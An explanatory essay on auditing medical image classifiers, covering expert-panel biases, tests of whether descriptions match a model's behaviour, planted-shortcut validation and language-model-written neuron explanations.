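Experts have good reason to consider realism, because a generator can draw a chest that no living person could have, and a classifier's response to such an image is little evidence of how it treats real patients. But shortcuts also lack a physiological rationale, so an expert who rejects attributes that don't make sense may discard the ones an auditor needs to find. The eyeliner attribute survived the selection, so the experts cannot have applied the criterion very strictly, but it may have led them to discard some of the other 27.

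This kind of filter makes a model look more sensible than it is. Suppose a classifier responds to 40 attributes, 20 of them medically plausible. If an expert keeps 12 of the plausible ones and 3 of the others, 80% of the attributes that reach the panel will make medical sense, compared with 50% of those the classifier uses. People can see the bias only by comparing the lists from before and after the selection. Lang and colleagues allow this comparison by publishing the complete list, with an expert's description of each attribute.

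A better question for the person making the selection is "could a real photograph look like this?" A clinical photographer could help answer it. The panel could also review a few randomly chosen rejected attributes. If 9 of 27 rejected attributes were shortcuts, a sample of five would include at least one shortcut 89% of the time.

An expert who describes counterfactual pairs can apply the same filter without telling anyone, by leaving out a change that seems unimportant, such as slightly different lighting. Researchers should therefore instruct experts to report changes even when they have no medical meaning.

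### Explaining any result after the fact

There are so many possible causes in medicine that a panel can usually explain an attribute whether it raises or lowers the output. For example, the classifier that predicted race from chest X-rays was less likely to predict that a patient was Black when the clavicles (collarbones) sat higher relative to the tops of the lungs.

Clavicles tend to look higher on bedside X-rays, which are taken from the front, than on standard ones, which are taken from behind. Black patients in the United States are hospitalized at higher rates, so the panel expected them to have more bedside X-rays. By that reasoning, high clavicles should have made the prediction "Black" more likely.

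A second idea also failed. Low bone density can lead to a stooped spine, which makes the clavicles look lower. It is less strongly associated with Black patients than with White patients, so high clavicles should again have made the prediction "Black" more likely.

The mix of X-rays in the dataset fits the observed direction. Staff took 68.9% of Black patients' X-rays from the front, compared with 75.9% of White patients'. Bedside X-rays are usually taken from the front, so a bedside X-ray was a slight clue that the patient was not Black.

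However, the published counts imply that a classifier given only the direction of the X-ray would have an AUC of about 53% for predicting whether a patient was Black, barely better than chance, while the actual classifier had an AUC of 96.1%. The mix of views might explain why clavicle position had some effect, but it explains very little of how the classifier predicts race. Lang and colleagues say that a complete explanation will require more investigation.

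An explanation gains support from a result only if it made that result more likely than the alternatives did. The relevant quantity is the ratio

P(result | explanation) / P(result | alternative)

The idea that Black patients have more bedside X-rays led to a clear prediction, and the result counted against it. The panel also suggested in its notes that a difference in how often Black and other patients stay in hospital may have affected the association. That explanation would fit an association in either direction, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the result is hardly evidence for it.

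In another case from the same paper, a classifier predicted sex from the retina, and more visible blood vessels in the choroid, the layer behind the retina, pushed its output towards "male". Earlier research had suggested the opposite. To explain this, the panel proposed that short-sightedness or pigmentation might differ between the men and women in this dataset. Yet the paper's discussion counts pigmentation in the same part of the eye as further evidence of known sex differences.

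An account probably contains explanations of this kind if every attribute has a reason and none is marked "unexplained". Panels can guard against them by writing down what each explanation predicts before they learn the direction. An explanation they think of afterwards is still useful, but only as a hypothesis to test on other data.

### Treating social causes as biological

Medical images show the body, where clinicians are trained to look for causes. When more prominent bones raised the race classifier's score for "Black", the medical expert on the panel thought of bone density. A research scientist wondered about anatomy or posture, and the social scientists pointed out that nutrition and surroundings can also affect bone density.

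The panel had other reasons for leaving the cause open. Race is a social category, the patients in this dataset had reported their own race, and people vary more genetically within racial groups than between them. The panel was also wary of the medical literature on the subject because of its history of scientific racism.

But the paper's discussion also states that associations with race are not biological phenomena, which the images don't establish either. The paper cites a study in which differences in bone density between young Black and White adults persisted after adjustment for body measurements, lifestyle and biochemistry. Unmeasured social causes, biological causes or both could explain the remaining difference, so ruling out biological causes in advance is also an assumption.

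Medical statistics can have social causes. Larger upper lungs, a sign of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, made the classifier less likely to predict "Black". Some studies report that this disease is less common among Black people, which seems to explain the effect. Others report that Black people are less likely to be screened for it, so the lower figure may partly reflect missed diagnoses. The panel thought the effect was probably due to confounding.

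In the eye photographs, paler eyelid margins raised the score for poor blood sugar control. The panel suggested a disease of the eyelid's oil glands that is more common in people with diabetes. The panel also noted make-up, hygiene, medication and irritants, but the paper's discussion includes only the gland disease, as a possible discovery. Make-up deserves at least as much attention, because eyeliner affected the haemoglobin predictions from the same collection of photographs.

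This distortion is likely when experts name an organ or a disease but the dataset has no information about income, referral or access to care. For every bodily explanation, investigators can ask the panel for a social or technical explanation that would produce the same picture, and for the measurement that would distinguish the two. Lang's panel did some of this when it asked whether the association with bone density would remain within a single age group, and whether the association with lung volume would remain if hospitals referred patients of different races at the same rate.

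### Missing the unexpected

People concentrating on one task often miss other things in plain view, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. Drew, Vo and Wolfe (2013), in *The invisible gorilla strikes again*, asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans of the lungs for nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 20 of the radiologists did not report it. Eye tracking showed that more than half of these 20 had looked straight at it.

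All 25 people without medical training also missed the gorilla, so expertise did not cause the misses. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding et al., 2024) reviewed this study and 13 other papers and found no clear evidence that expertise makes the problem better or worse. In the largest study, only 34 of 699 anaesthetists and residents noticed a gorilla's head in a chest X-ray, with little difference between experienced and inexperienced doctors.

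Experts can miss medically relevant findings too. In another study in the review, 50 radiologists searched for lung nodules in a scan that also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three did not report the mass, and 15 did not report the lymph nodes.

These rates probably overstate the problem for an audit, because the radiologists were looking for a specific target, while an expert who describes a counterfactual pair has to list every difference. But dermatologists who expect to see signs of melanoma may look for those signs anyway. Laboratory studies suggest that people are more likely to notice an unexpected object if it resembles what they are looking for. A dermatologist might therefore notice a new kind of border more readily than a change in the lighting.

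People also start to look for an unexpected object once they have seen it, so Hults and colleagues accept only the first appearance as a true test. Suppose an expert in an audit sees image pairs in random order, never mentions a pink tint in the first 60, and then reports it in a third of the rest. The expert has probably learned to see the tint, and should look at the early pairs again.

Asking experts about a specific feature makes them much less likely to miss it. Hults and colleagues describe a study of MRI scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Neuroradiologists doing a routine reading missed the lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion missed them in 4.5 patients on average.

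### One false photograph and 31 dermatologists

Experts can also fail to use knowledge they have. In *When expertise fails*, Shapiro, Cohen and colleagues (2026) showed 31 dermatologists four photographs of vitiligo, a disease that removes pigment from patches of skin. ChatGPT-5 had generated one of them, and the dermatologists did not know how many were artificial. The generated face had several mistakes. Its eyebrows and beard stayed dark where they crossed white skin, although vitiligo often whitens hair too, and it had a rectangular block of pigment on the nose.

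| Group | Called the generated image AI-generated | Called a real image AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| 9 residents | 8 of 9 (89%) | 12 of 27 (44%) |
| 19 senior dermatologists | 8 of 19 (42%) | 34 of 57 (60%) |
| 3 leading vitiligo specialists | 0 of 3 | 6 of 9 (67%) |

The last column is derived from the paper's accuracy figures. The investigators then revealed the answer and asked what in the image pointed to it. All three specialists named the dark hair, but none of the residents did.

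Shapiro and colleagues suggest that the experienced dermatologists quickly recognised vitiligo and did not go on to ask whether the image was genuine. That explanation does not fit the last column very well, because these dermatologists were suspicious of many images and suspected the real ones more often than the generated one. Perhaps the generated face looked more like their idea of vitiligo than the real faces did.

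These results come from a single generated image, and another image might have produced a different ranking. The experienced dermatologists were also older, and the odds of spotting the image fell by about 12% with each year of age. Younger doctors may have seen more AI-generated pictures. The results are a reason to include people with different amounts of experience in an audit, but not to prefer residents.

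### Lacking a word for a visible change

The residents in the vitiligo study could usually tell that something was wrong, but they called it "texture" or "digital noise", or said that the image looked off. Specialists have words for what they need to describe in diagnosis, which rarely includes a slight change in grain or sharpness. Lang's experts also had trouble finding words for what they saw in some of the animations.

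The investigators' coding may have made the residents look less perceptive than they were. The investigators had chosen five biological errors in advance and recorded remarks about texture as non-specific, although odd texture may have been what showed the residents that the image was false. The investigators who coded the answers also knew which image was false. In an audit, "strange texture" should count as a possible attribute.

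Experts without a suitable word may also use the nearest medical term. In the data, one term will then cover several different changes, perhaps marked in different parts of the image. Vague words such as "softer" and "flatter" can also be informative. If experts use them in 20% of one classifier's pairs and 5% of its sham pairs, they are probably seeing something real.

A matching task like the one in *Explaining in Style* can show whether the problem is vocabulary. If dermatologists can reliably recognise a change in new images without naming it, the change is visible and consistent, and a photographer may have a word for it. If they cannot, the images may show several different changes, or one too faint to recognise.

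### Signals no person can see

A classifier can add up many changes that are each too small to notice. Take a simple one that multiplies every pixel value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds a constant b, and turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

z = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b

score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If we change every pixel by a tiny amount ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, z rises by

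ε × Σ |wᵢ|

A 512 × 512 greyscale image has 262,144 pixels. Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.001 and ε is a single step on a scale with 255 steps from black to white. Then z rises by about 1.03, which is enough to move a score from 0.27 to 0.51, across a threshold of 0.50, even though the two images would look identical.

The classifiers in these audits are more complicated, but tiny changes can fool them too. Ilanchezian and colleagues trained their second retinal classifier to resist such changes.

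It is hard to say how much medical classifiers rely on invisible signals in practice. Lang and colleagues trained classifiers that predicted sex from the retina and race from chest X-rays very accurately, although clinicians do not learn to make either prediction from these images. The panel discussed only four of the classifiers' attributes, and the study did not measure how much of the accuracy these account for. The rest could come from faint patterns or from visible attributes that nobody discussed. Experts may be unable to do a task even when the signal is visible, as the eyeliner example shows.

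The dermatology audit may have missed some faint signals, because DeGrave and colleagues adjusted the generator until the differences were obvious. A generator tuned this way tends to make changes that people can see, even if the classifier also responds to fainter ones.

When two images look the same to experts but get very different scores, the system is responding to something the experts can't see. Investigators can subtract one image from the other and multiply the result by, say, 50, which may reveal a faint edge or tint that experts can name. If only speckle appears, experts can't describe the signal, and investigators should report the share of pairs that remain unexplained.

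### Why expertise is still necessary

Investigators still have reason to use medical specialists, who can give descriptions specific enough to test. Once the vitiligo specialists knew that the image was false, they could say that the hair should have been white. Someone can test that remark on a model by whitening the hair and scoring the image again, whereas there is no obvious way to test a remark like "it looks off".

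Experience can also help people notice things that matter in their work. Hults and colleagues mention a simulated traffic stop in which 58% of police trainees failed to notice a gun on the dashboard, compared with 33% of experienced officers.

Expectations do not always override what people see. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of images, each with a normal version and one altered to show an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. Twenty-five people saw each image for a few seconds and chose the number from four options. Their majority answer was correct for 98.9% of the normal images and 97.5% of the altered ones. However, a majority vote hides individual mistakes, and the question told people exactly what to count. The result therefore supports asking direct questions, but it is not evidence that people would have mentioned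 the ears unprompted.

The same study gives a reason not to replace experts with vision-language models. The average accuracy of 16 models fell from 91.6% on the normal images to 49.5% on the altered ones, and 77% of their wrong answers on the altered images were the usual number. The models did worst when a part was missing, so an audit that used a vision-language model to describe images could miss the removal of a familiar feature.

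### Which remedies have evidence

Some advice comes from ordinary medical practice. For mammograms, *Why we still miss breast cancers* recommends checklists, structured reports, short breaks and a second reader. The evidence for remedies that an audit could use varies a good deal:

| Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Asking directly about a named attribute | Tested on MRI scans, where the readers who knew what to look for missed far fewer lesions |
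| A mixed panel | Examples from Lang's study, which had no specialist-only panel for comparison |
| Lay viewers beside experts | Indirect and conflicting |
| Asking for more differences after the first | Inferred from findings that one abnormality can distract radiologists from another |
| Written predictions | One informative case, the corneal arcus |

Direct questions work only for attributes that someone has already thought of, so they suit a second round, in which investigators ask every expert about attributes that only one expert named in the first round.

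Mixed panels seem most useful for explanations, judging by the corneal arcus and bone density cases. Hults and colleagues also suggest adding reviewers with different expectations or goals to catch what others miss, but they did not test this.

Lay viewers were less easily distracted by a nodule than radiologists, but they also missed the gorilla. What they are looking for may matter more than their lack of training. It would be sensible to ask lay viewers only what has changed, without mentioning a disease, and to keep their answers separate from the experts'.

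Experts who are required to list more differences may invent some when they run out of real ones. Suppose an attribute differs in 3% of pairs, and an expert notices it 30% of the time and falsely reports it in 5% of the other pairs. About 16% of the reports are then correct. If pressure to write more raises these rates to 45% and 20%, the expert finds more of the real differences, but only about 7% of the reports are correct. Asking "is there anything else, for example in the background?" and accepting "no" as an answer is better than requiring more differences.

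Before learning whether an attribute raises or lowers the score, each panellist can quickly write down a prediction ("raises the score", "lowers it" or "don't know") and a reason. Someone guessing on 15 attributes would get 12 or more right less than 2% of the time. A panel that does no better than guessing should not put much trust in the explanations it thinks of after learning the answers.

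## Testing the descriptions against the model

Experts can agree on a description that is wrong about the model. Suppose a generator adds hair to the skin whenever it makes a mole paler, and the classifier responds only to the paleness. Eight careful dermatologists will all report more hair in the "benign" images, and they will be right about the images. They would report the same thing if the classifier did respond to hair, so their agreement can't help us decide whether it does.

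Agreement is still worth having, because nobody can test a term that each expert uses differently. But to find out whether a description is faithful, someone has to compare it with what the model does. There are four main ways to do this:

| Test | What a pass shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Change only the named attribute | The change moves the output | The edit may have changed something else too |
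| Predict outputs from the description | The description fits new inputs | The attribute may only accompany the real cause |
| Recognise the feature from the description | Other people can apply the words consistently | The model may not use the feature |
| Plant a shortcut in a model | The whole procedure can find a known fault | Natural faults may be fainter |

### Changing only the named attribute

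The most direct test is to alter the attribute and score the image again. For hair, the steps could be:

1. Define the change, such as removing all the hair from the skin around the mole.
2. Make the change in a few hundred photographs that the experts did not see.
3. Calculate f(x′) − f(x) for each photograph.
4. Run the same hair-removal program on patches of hairless skin, and compare the results.

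The last step is to run the program on hairless skin as a control. If the program slightly smooths everything it edits, and smoothing hairless skin lowers the score just as much, the classifier is probably responding to the smoothness.

The size of the change also matters, since a large enough change to almost anything will affect a classifier. In their colour test, DeGrave and colleagues marked on the graph the average colour difference between images in the pairs where dermatologists had called one image pinker, so readers can see how each classifier responds to a shift towards pink about as large as the one the experts saw. Investigators could also measure how much other attributes differ within the pairs before deciding how far to change them.

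If the score moves as expected and the control edit has little effect, the description is faithful for images like these.

Few attributes can be changed for this test without also changing something else in the image. Hair hides the skin beneath it, so a program that removes hair has to generate the skin underneath. A pigment network consists of pigment, so adding one usually darkens the mole. Image generators also tend to change several attributes together.

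In *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021) call this kind of image editing an unsolved problem. Their generator represents a face as a list of internal settings, z. Ideally, one setting would control hair colour and another would control the smile. But a generator in which each setting changes a bit of both could produce the same collection of faces, so the images alone cannot determine which settings are right. The researchers used a design that tends to separate attributes in practice, then checked the results.

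Investigators can sometimes correct for a side effect. Suppose adding hair lowers the score by 0.10 but also darkens the mole. If darkening the mole by the same amount without adding hair raises the score by 0.04, the hair itself probably lowers it by about 0.14. This assumes that the two effects add up, which may be wrong if hair matters less on a dark mole.

For some attributes, taking new photographs is better than editing existing ones with software. A photographer can take pictures of the same mole with and without a ruler, or before and after shaving the skin around it. This produces real images, but it is only practical for a few dozen moles.

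Rodríguez and colleagues also have a way to find attributes that a stronger one has hidden. Generators often change the very thing that the classifier is supposed to detect, such as the smile for a smile classifier, which reveals nothing about its biases. The researchers estimate how strongly each setting j affects the classifier's output y:

Fⱼⱼ = average of (∂ ln p(y|z) / ∂zⱼ)²

They then hold the most influential settings fixed, so the generator has to vary the others. In one of their examples, several altered photographs of a bald man changed the classifier's output, but some also gave him hair. Only the versions that left him bald reveal a weakness in the classifier. In a skin-cancer audit, investigators who have confirmed the effect of dark pigment could hold pigment fixed and generate new pairs, so that it no longer distracts the experts.

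### Predicting the output on new inputs

Investigators can test a description on unaltered photographs, even if they cannot edit the attribute it describes. They give the description and a set of new photographs to a reader who took no part in the study. The reader predicts whether the classifier will call each photograph "benign" or "malignant", and the investigators compare the predictions with the classifier's outputs.

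For example, suppose that a reader gets these results on 100 photographs:

| | Classifier's output: malignant | Classifier's output: benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reader predicts malignant** | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| **Reader predicts benign** | 12 | 62 | 74 |
| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The reader is right about 80 photographs (18 + 62), which sounds good. But someone who had never seen the description could get 70 right by always answering "benign". The useful figure is how much of the gap between this baseline and a perfect result the description closes:

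(80 − 70) / (100 − 70) = 1/3

The description closes a third of the gap, but this estimate is uncertain with only 100 photographs. The reader beat the baseline on 18 photographs, where they correctly predicted that the model's output would be "malignant", and lost to it on 8, where the output was "benign" and they predicted wrongly. A split at least this uneven among 26 photographs would happen by chance about 8% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the share of the gap closed runs from almost nothing to about two thirds. With 400 photographs and the same proportions, it would run from about 17% to 50%.

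Always guessing the more common output is also too weak a baseline if the reader is a dermatologist. Most of the classifiers in the dermatology audit broadly agreed with dermatologists, so a dermatologist could predict many outputs without any description. If one dermatologist predicts 80 of 100 outputs correctly with the description and a similar dermatologist predicts 76 without it, the description adds only 4 correct predictions, a sixth of the 24 missed without it. The predictions with and without the description should come from different people, or from the same people using different photographs, so that nobody remembers an earlier answer.

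The photographs should be a random sample of those the classifier will be used on. If investigators choose only photographs with scores below 0.1 or above 0.9, even a crude description will do well.

A description can pass this test and still name the wrong cause. If clinics usually put a ruler beside pale, harmless moles, "it responds to rulers" will predict many outputs of a classifier that responds only to paleness. A faithful description can also fail the test because the reader doesn't know what an atypical pigment network looks like.

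### How OpenAI scored explanations of neurons

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, used a version of this test on a very large scale in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). The paper covers the neurons of GPT-2, an older language model. A neuron here is a small unit inside the model whose activity rises and falls from word to word.

*Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), describes how researchers tested explanations of neurons in GPT-2. The researchers ran 50,000 text samples through GPT-2 and took the 20 that activated a given neuron most. GPT-4, a much larger model, used examples of the neuron's activity to write a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. A model then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activity on other text. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and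 actual activity.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-4's explanations with ones written by human contractors, and the contractors' were better. GPT-4 explained 307,200 neurons. A little over 1,000 of its explanations (about one in 300) scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly.

A low score does not necessarily mean that the explanation is wrong. The model predicted less accurately than people did, so some good explanations may have scored low because the model used them poorly. Many neurons may also respond to several unrelated things, so no short explanation could fit them. An auditor would face the same doubt if someone reading a description of a classifier predicted its outputs badly. To resolve it, the auditor could give that reader a correct description of a simple classifier and see how well they predict its outputs.

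The correlation can also be high when the predictions are on the wrong scale. If a neuron's activity on three words is 10, 20 and 30 and the reader predicts 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is 1, although every prediction is far too low. If a classifier uses a threshold, an error of this kind could put many images on the wrong side of it.

The researchers had a more direct score, which Atkinson and Feucht call the gold standard. They replaced the neuron's real activity with the predicted activity and measured how much GPT-2's predictions of the next word changed. They compared this with the change from replacing the activity with a constant, its average:

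score = 1 − (change using the predicted activity) / (change using the average)

A score of 1 means that GPT-2 behaved just as it would with the real neuron, and 0 means that the explanation was no better than the constant. By the same formula, the reader of the skin-cancer description scores one third (1 − 20/30), with 20 errors against the baseline's 30. This score takes a lot of computing, so the researchers mostly relied on the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

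OpenAI warns that even a high-scoring explanation could fail on new kinds of text, because it describes a correlation. The explanation also covers only what activates the neuron, not what the neuron does. A neuron that responds to full stops might help GPT-2 to capitalise the next word or to count sentences. "Responds to full stops" would predict the neuron's activity equally well in both cases, but changing the neuron would have different effects.

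Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested GPT-4's explanations more strictly. They first checked whether a neuron responds to all the text that fits its explanation and to nothing else, which catches explanations that are too broad or too narrow. They then intervened on the neuron to see whether the model uses it to represent the concept. Even the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates and little or no causal effect. A good prediction score therefore seems an unsafe substitute for an intervention.

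An audit of images can borrow the first of Huang and colleagues' checks. If experts say that Scanoma's score rises with pinkness, the investigators should look for pink photographs with low scores, which show where the claim fails, and for high-scoring photographs that are not pink, which show how much the claim leaves out.

Looking only at the examples that activate a feature most strongly would miss other text it responds to. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) therefore proposes guidelines for writing explanations that hold over a wider range of activating text, and adds a way to score explanations by intervention.

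### Teaching a colon-cancer feature to pathologists

Some descriptions make sense only to the person who wrote them. Investigators can test for this by giving a description to new experts and asking them to pick out the images that have the feature. The images should include clear examples, borderline cases and lookalikes, since it is easy to tell a clear example from something completely different.

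In the best-known case, researchers found a feature through a colon-cancer model. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) trained a system to predict from microscope slides which patients would die of their cancer. They developed it on 3,652 cases without specifying which features it should use. On two further sets of patients, its AUC for five-year survival was 0.70 and 0.69.

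The researchers wanted to know what the system's risk scores depended on. Known clinical features, such as how far the tumour had spread, explained only 18% of the variation in the scores. The researchers then used a separate image-similarity model to sort small patches of the slides into 200 groups. The amount of each group in a patient's slides explained 73% of the variation in one set of patients and 80% in the other. Ten selected groups explained 57% and 61%, respectively.

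Three pathologists reviewed sample patches from these ten groups and described them. The group most strongly linked to high risk showed small clusters of abnormal-looking tumour cells beside a lot of fat. The researchers named this pattern the tumour-adipose feature, and annotators later identified it with 87.0% to 95.5% accuracy.

Another description begins "out of focus regions". These blurry patches were associated with lower risk scores in both sets of patients, though the association was statistically significant in only one. Focus has no obvious connection with survival, so the model may be using blur as a shortcut, or the association may be an accident of how the patches were grouped (they also showed mostly low-grade tumour). The pathologists did well to record the blur as well as the tumour.

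The 73% and 80% figures are evidence about the groups, which a computer identified and measured. They do not test the pathologists' descriptions, because nobody used those descriptions to predict a risk score. The figures are also correlations, since the researchers did not add fat to a slide and check whether its score changed. Even if all ten descriptions were perfect, they would leave about 40% of the variation unexplained.

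In *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning-Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023), two pathologists learned the feature and scored it themselves on an independent set of colon-cancer cases from 2013 to 2015. Their scoring was reproducible and separated patients with better and worse survival. L'Imperio and colleagues add that making the scoring broadly reproducible will take more work, which is reasonable given that only two pathologists took part.

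This is strong evidence that experts can learn a feature from a description and examples. But the study tested whether the feature predicts patients' survival. A test of faithfulness to the model would compare the pathologists' scores with the model's risk scores. The two tests can have opposite results. If the system does use blur as a shortcut, "blurry patches lower the score" would be faithful to the model but useless for predicting a patient's survival.

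Google's *Learning from deep learning* (2023) reports what was, to its authors' knowledge, the first demonstration that medical experts can learn new prognostic features from machine learning. The feature's novelty is debatable. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (2024) points out that pathologists had independently described something very similar, called SARIFA, in which tumour cells touch fat cells with no connective tissue between them.

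A model and pathologists separately arrived at nearly the same feature, which is reassuring. In *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer*, an analysis of over 4,000 patients, direct contact between tumour and fat was also more common among patients with high model scores. Several known warning signs, including poorly differentiated tumour cells, were more common in these patients too, so contact with fat is at most part of what such models respond to.

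The difference between the two definitions still matters for an audit. A pathologist who has learned SARIFA may require direct contact, although the patches from Wulczyn and colleagues showed tumour cells next to or mixed with fat. The meta-analysis *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)* reports that studies of SARIFA record it only as present or absent, while patients with more of the model-derived feature have a higher risk. Experts who replace a model's feature with a familiar one may therefore lose information about how much of it is present and exactly what it includes.

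Sometimes no definition will fit a group of patches. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors*, which used the same general approach, notes that one machine-made group may contain several kinds of tissue. New experts would then disagree about some patches however well the first experts had worded the definition.

New experts may also learn more from the example images than from the words. Investigators can test this by giving one group only the words, a second group only the images, and a third group both. If the words alone are not enough, the published account needs to include the images.

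People can reliably recognise a feature that hardly affects the model. *Explaining in Style* compared the attributes found by its method with those from an older selection method, on a classifier that separates healthy from sick leaves. Participants recognised each method's attributes about 91% of the time. But changing the new method's top ten attributes reversed the classifier's decision for 91% of images, while changing the older method's top ten reversed it for only 15%.

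### Planting a shortcut

Most audits have no answer key, but investigators can make one by training a model to rely on a shortcut they chose. They then run the usual procedure with experts who do not know about the shortcut and see whether anyone reports it.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested three kinds of explanation by planting shortcuts in training images. They trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to every training image of one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

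They also checked whether each model had learned the shortcut. They added the shortcut to images that lacked it and that the model had assigned to another class, then counted how many moved to the class the shortcut marked. They called a model flawed if more than 85% moved, and sound if fewer than 10% did for every shortcut and class. The check is needed because experts can't be blamed for missing a shortcut that the model doesn't use.

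The heat maps often highlighted the tag even for sound models, which did not use it. On hand X-rays with the tag, the researchers measured how closely each map resembled an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical and unrelated images score well below 0.1. The average was 0.65 to 0.81 for flawed models, depending on the heat-map technique, and still 0.46 to 0.61 for sound ones. A radiologist could therefore report accurately that a map highlights the tag and still lead readers to believe, wrongly, that the model uses it.

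Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers randomly chose which participants to tell about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Flawed model, not told | Flawed model, told |
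|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the predictions | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants clearly rejected the flawed model only when they knew about its shortcuts and were shown how important named concepts were to the model. Someone has to supply these concepts ("stripes", for example) in advance. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations was effective for people who did not know what to look for.

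That judgment may be slightly too harsh. Among participants who were not told about the shortcuts, heat maps and named concepts lowered the median rating of the flawed model from 4 to 3 while leaving the sound model at 4. The explanations seem to have made people more doubtful of the flawed model, but not enough to reject it. The medians are also rough. Without any explanation, participants who knew about the shortcuts preferred the flawed model to the sound one.

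*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective for finding unknown shortcuts. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task. However, a score calculated from the explanations cannot show whether a person looking at them would notice the shortcut.

The user study is only indirect evidence about expert descriptions. Its participants were not specialists, rated a model instead of describing what they saw, and saw no counterfactual pairs. The checklist audit by Rahman and colleagues passed a test with known answers, but a trained network produced the descriptions. To test dermatologists, investigators could train ten copies of a skin-cancer classifier, each with a different planted shortcut, and mix their counterfactual pairs with the real ones. If the dermatologists named 8 of the 10 shortcuts,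 the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 49% to 94%.

Success with planted shortcuts can make a procedure look better than it is. A shortcut that moves 85% of images to another class is much stronger than one that changes the score by 0.1, and a printed tag is easier to see than a change of contrast. Even when the shortcut was known, the heat maps and the concept method revealed the blurred background poorly. Investigators can plant weaker shortcuts by adding them to only 60% or 80% of the malignant photographs, and can include some that are hard to see. Finding the shortcuts in the copies supports the procedure, but because the copies are different models from the original, the descriptions of the original still need to be tested separately.

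### Language models as authors of descriptions

A language model can write thousands of descriptions for the price of a few hours of a specialist's time. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimates that explaining 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with one freely available model, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods. It also reports that the explanations are similar to those people find.

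Direct comparisons of human and language-model explanations in 2023 and 2024 gave mixed results. GPT-4 did worse than the contractors in OpenAI's study. Atkinson and Feucht describe two projects with the opposite result. In one, language models summarised the phrases that most activated features of BERT, and the models' explanations scored higher than human ones. The score measured how much a feature's activity rose on new text that a language model had written to fit the explanation.

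The other project, MAIA, gave tools for studying a vision model to a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. GPT-4 could use them to find the images that most activate a neuron, generate new images, edit them and measure the neuron's response. People received the same tools and instructions. For artificial neurons whose correct descriptions were known, human judges slightly preferred MAIA's descriptions to those written by people.

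In a larger project on the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, machine-written descriptions averaged 0.61 on an automated quality measure, and descriptions written by the investigators averaged 0.55. This difference is hard to interpret because an automated judge may give higher scores to the way language models phrase things. OpenAI's researchers had similarly worried that an explanation could help the model that reads it in ways that make no sense to people, but they found that people did prefer the explanations with higher scores.

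None of these comparisons involved doctors describing medical images, and the models in them are now old, so GPT-4's 2023 result is poor evidence of how a 2026 model would compare with a dermatologist. More recent work has mainly found specific weaknesses. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) shows that highly rated descriptions can fail on new text, and Alzahrani and colleagues (2026) show that vision-language models tend to report what is usual instead of what is in the picture.

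Language models also tend to write descriptions that are too vague to be proved wrong. For example, "changes in skin appearance" fits nearly every counterfactual pair, so it predicts nothing. Huang and colleagues suggest that if explanations need a more precise form of English, which readers would have to learn, a formal language such as a programming language may be better. Dermatologists, however, already have a partly standardised vocabulary.

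Specialists overlook things too, and they usually see a fixed set of images. MAIA could test its ideas immediately, and OpenAI raised GPT-4's scores by prompting it to generate possible counterexamples and revise its explanations. After finalizing their blinded descriptions, dermatologists could also test and revise their ideas if they had a simple tool for editing the mole in an image and seeing the model's new score.

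OpenAI also notes that a neuron may represent something people have no word for. Language models learn their vocabulary from human writing, so they may have no word for it either.

A fair comparison would give dermatologists and a vision-language model the same 100 counterfactual pairs, without the scores or any patient records. Someone who doesn't know who wrote which remarks would code both sets using the same codebook, to remove differences of style. Three groups of new readers would then predict the classifier's outputs on new photographs, one using the dermatologists' list, one using the vision-language model's list, and one using both. If each list alone closes a third of the gap and both together close half, the lists cover partly different attributes, and the auditor should keep both.
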